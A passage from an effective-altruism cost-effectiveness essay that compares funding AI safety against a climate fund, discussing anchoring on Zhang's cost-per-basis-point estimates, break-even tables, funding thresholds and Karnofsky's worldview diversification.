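A stated rate can also mislead people through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number they see. In September 2022, ten months after he suggested paying $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, Zhang warned that his figures could cause information cascades, in which people copy an earlier judgement instead of relying on their own evidence. Many sources then seem to agree, although they all repeat the same guess.

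In an unpublished document, Thomas Kwa worked backwards from the figures to price many other projects, according to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. Lifland turned them into a cost per life. Grilo included them in his list of funding bars, and Sempere put them first in his own review of past thresholds. A reader who came across all four might think they supported each other, but they all used the same figures.

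Grilo's use of Zhang's estimate shows how much one guess can change the result. He took Zhang's middle figure of $300 million per basis point, or 3.33 basis points per billion dollars, as one of six bars. The median was 2.17, halfway between the middle two bars, 1 and Zhang's 3.33. It would have been 3.5 with Zhang's $100 million figure and 1 with his $1 billion figure. A footnote quotes Zhang calling his thoughts "very fragile", but the summary gives only the final bar, converted to about 8,000 tonnes per dollar.

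A figure like 2.17 also looks more precise than the guesses behind it. A reader anchored on Grilo's factor-of-three shortfall would think a slightly better climate charity could close the gap, but at $2 per tonne the factor is about 16,000.

Zhang still thought his numbers were reasonable, partly because other people had reached similar ones independently. One was a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, a different person from Oliver Habryka, who had also answered Zhang's question, so theirs were two separate opinions. Even so, people who discuss the same projects and draw on the same funders may share the same mistakes.

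Keeping exchange rates private would not stop people copying each other, because they could still copy a respected funder's grants without knowing the reasons for them. Readers can trace much of this cascade because Grilo and Sempere named their sources, though they can't do the same for Kwa's document, which is private. The better remedy is to publish how each figure was reached and how many separate judgements support it.

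### Break-even values and ranges

A donor who distrusts exchange rates can leave the most doubtful input blank and work out what value it would need for one cause to compete with the other. A researcher on Rethink Priorities' climate comparison said it was meant to show "what you would need to believe" for climate to compete with global health.

Our donor can do this by dividing an estimated cost per basis point by $2 per tonne, which gives the number of tonnes that the same money would avert. The table assumes world emissions of 55 billion tonnes a year and 0.0002 deaths per tonne.

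| Cost per basis point | Tonnes the same money averts | Time the world takes to emit them | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 million (Sempere's median) | 13.5 million | 2 hours | 2,700 |
| $250 million (Denkenberger's median) | 125 million | 20 hours | 25,000 |
| $12.5 billion (high end of Denkenberger's range) | 6.25 billion | 6 weeks | 1.25 million |

At Denkenberger's median, the donor is choosing between cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 and stopping all the world's emissions for 20 hours. Many people can make that choice without a theory of how much the future is worth. Counting only people alive today, the cut in risk saves an expected 800,000 lives, far more than the 25,000 saved by stopping emissions. At the high end of Denkenberger's range, the climate fund saves more lives. This method still relies on estimates of deaths per tonne and dollars per tonne, but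 it shows how wrong the AI estimate would have to be to change the decision.

Giving a range is another way to avoid false precision. On existential risk alone, AI safety led by a factor of between 60 and 40 million across the main estimates, so the donor can choose without knowing the exact factor, provided that safety work does more good than harm. For people alive today, Denkenberger's range makes AI safety between 0.64 and 400 times as cost-effective as the climate fund. Either option could be more cost-effective within that range, so the donor still needs a way to weigh its parts, such as averaging or a prior.

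### Funding thresholds

A threshold lets a funder judge each project separately. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends eagerly funding projects that cost less than Sempere's $5.4 million per basis point of existential risk reduced, and sets a ceiling of about $3 billion per basis point. To get the ceiling, Sempere imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and reduces existential risk from 100% to zero. The middle of those ranges comes to about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion per basis point. He treats anything more expensive as a sign of gross inefficiency, though he admits that a limit for all of humanity doesn't strictly apply to a small donor.

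The climate fund costs $7.5 trillion per basis point, about 2,500 times the ceiling. Even with Ord's estimate of climate risk, it costs 250 times the ceiling. At Denkenberger's median, AI safety costs much less than the ceiling but far more than $5.4 million, so it is worth considering but not an obvious bargain.

Funders also have to decide which threshold to use. Denkenberger objected that Grilo's list mixed thresholds for grants made now with Open Philanthropy's $20 billion threshold, which applies to the last dollar it expects to spend. He prefers the last-dollar threshold for urgent work, because a funder that will eventually pay that price gains by paying it early. He thought climate grants could then qualify while being about 100 times less cost-effective. Grilo replied that Open Philanthropy's threshold was lenient mainly because it was deliberately conservative. At $2 per tonne,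 the climate fund misses even that threshold by a factor of 375.

These thresholds can rule out the climate fund as a way to reduce existential risk, but they don't count the deaths it prevents from heat and air pollution. To assess that benefit, the donor would need another threshold, such as the one for global health grants, and would then have two results in different units.

### Separate budgets

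A funder can also give each worldview, or set of moral and factual beliefs, its own budget. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains why Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, did this. The argument relies partly on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that in many causes ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

Suppose there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good a guide to giving as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good under an ordinary worldview, then:

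whole budget on the best worldview: 5 × 2 = 10 units

budget split evenly: 5 + 9 = 14 units

With the same returns, splitting evenly stops being better once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. AI safety's 32-fold lead for people alive today is well past that point. Karnofsky himself says that a lead of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. The argument also concerns funders that give tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause, whereas our donor's $100,000 is too small to noticeably reduce either fund's returns.

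He gives another argument that doesn't depend on comparing amounts of good. People with incommensurable values could agree on rules before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever gets the money will put some into each person's favourite cause, until returns fall sharply. Under his assumption about returns, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved by their own values, and the others gain far more. A climate donor and an AI safety donor could both accept such a rule without agreeing on how many tonnes equal a basis point.

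The rule doesn't set the size of each budget. In a later update, Open Philanthropy suggests giving more to worldviews that have outstanding opportunities by their own standards, but expects the process to need "a large number of deep judgment calls". Rethink Priorities objects that funders who fix budgets by cause may not notice when the best grants in one cause become better than those in another. By its count, only 2% of the resources that effective altruists spent on prioritisation in 2025 went to comparing across causes.

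Separate budgets therefore suit a large foundation that takes several views seriously. Our donor could also split the $100,000, as a compromise between values or because the two grants seem on a par. But if the donor wants to do the most expected good, a split is worse than giving everything to the more cost-effective fund, unless the two are equally cost-effective. The donor has to convert to know whether they are.
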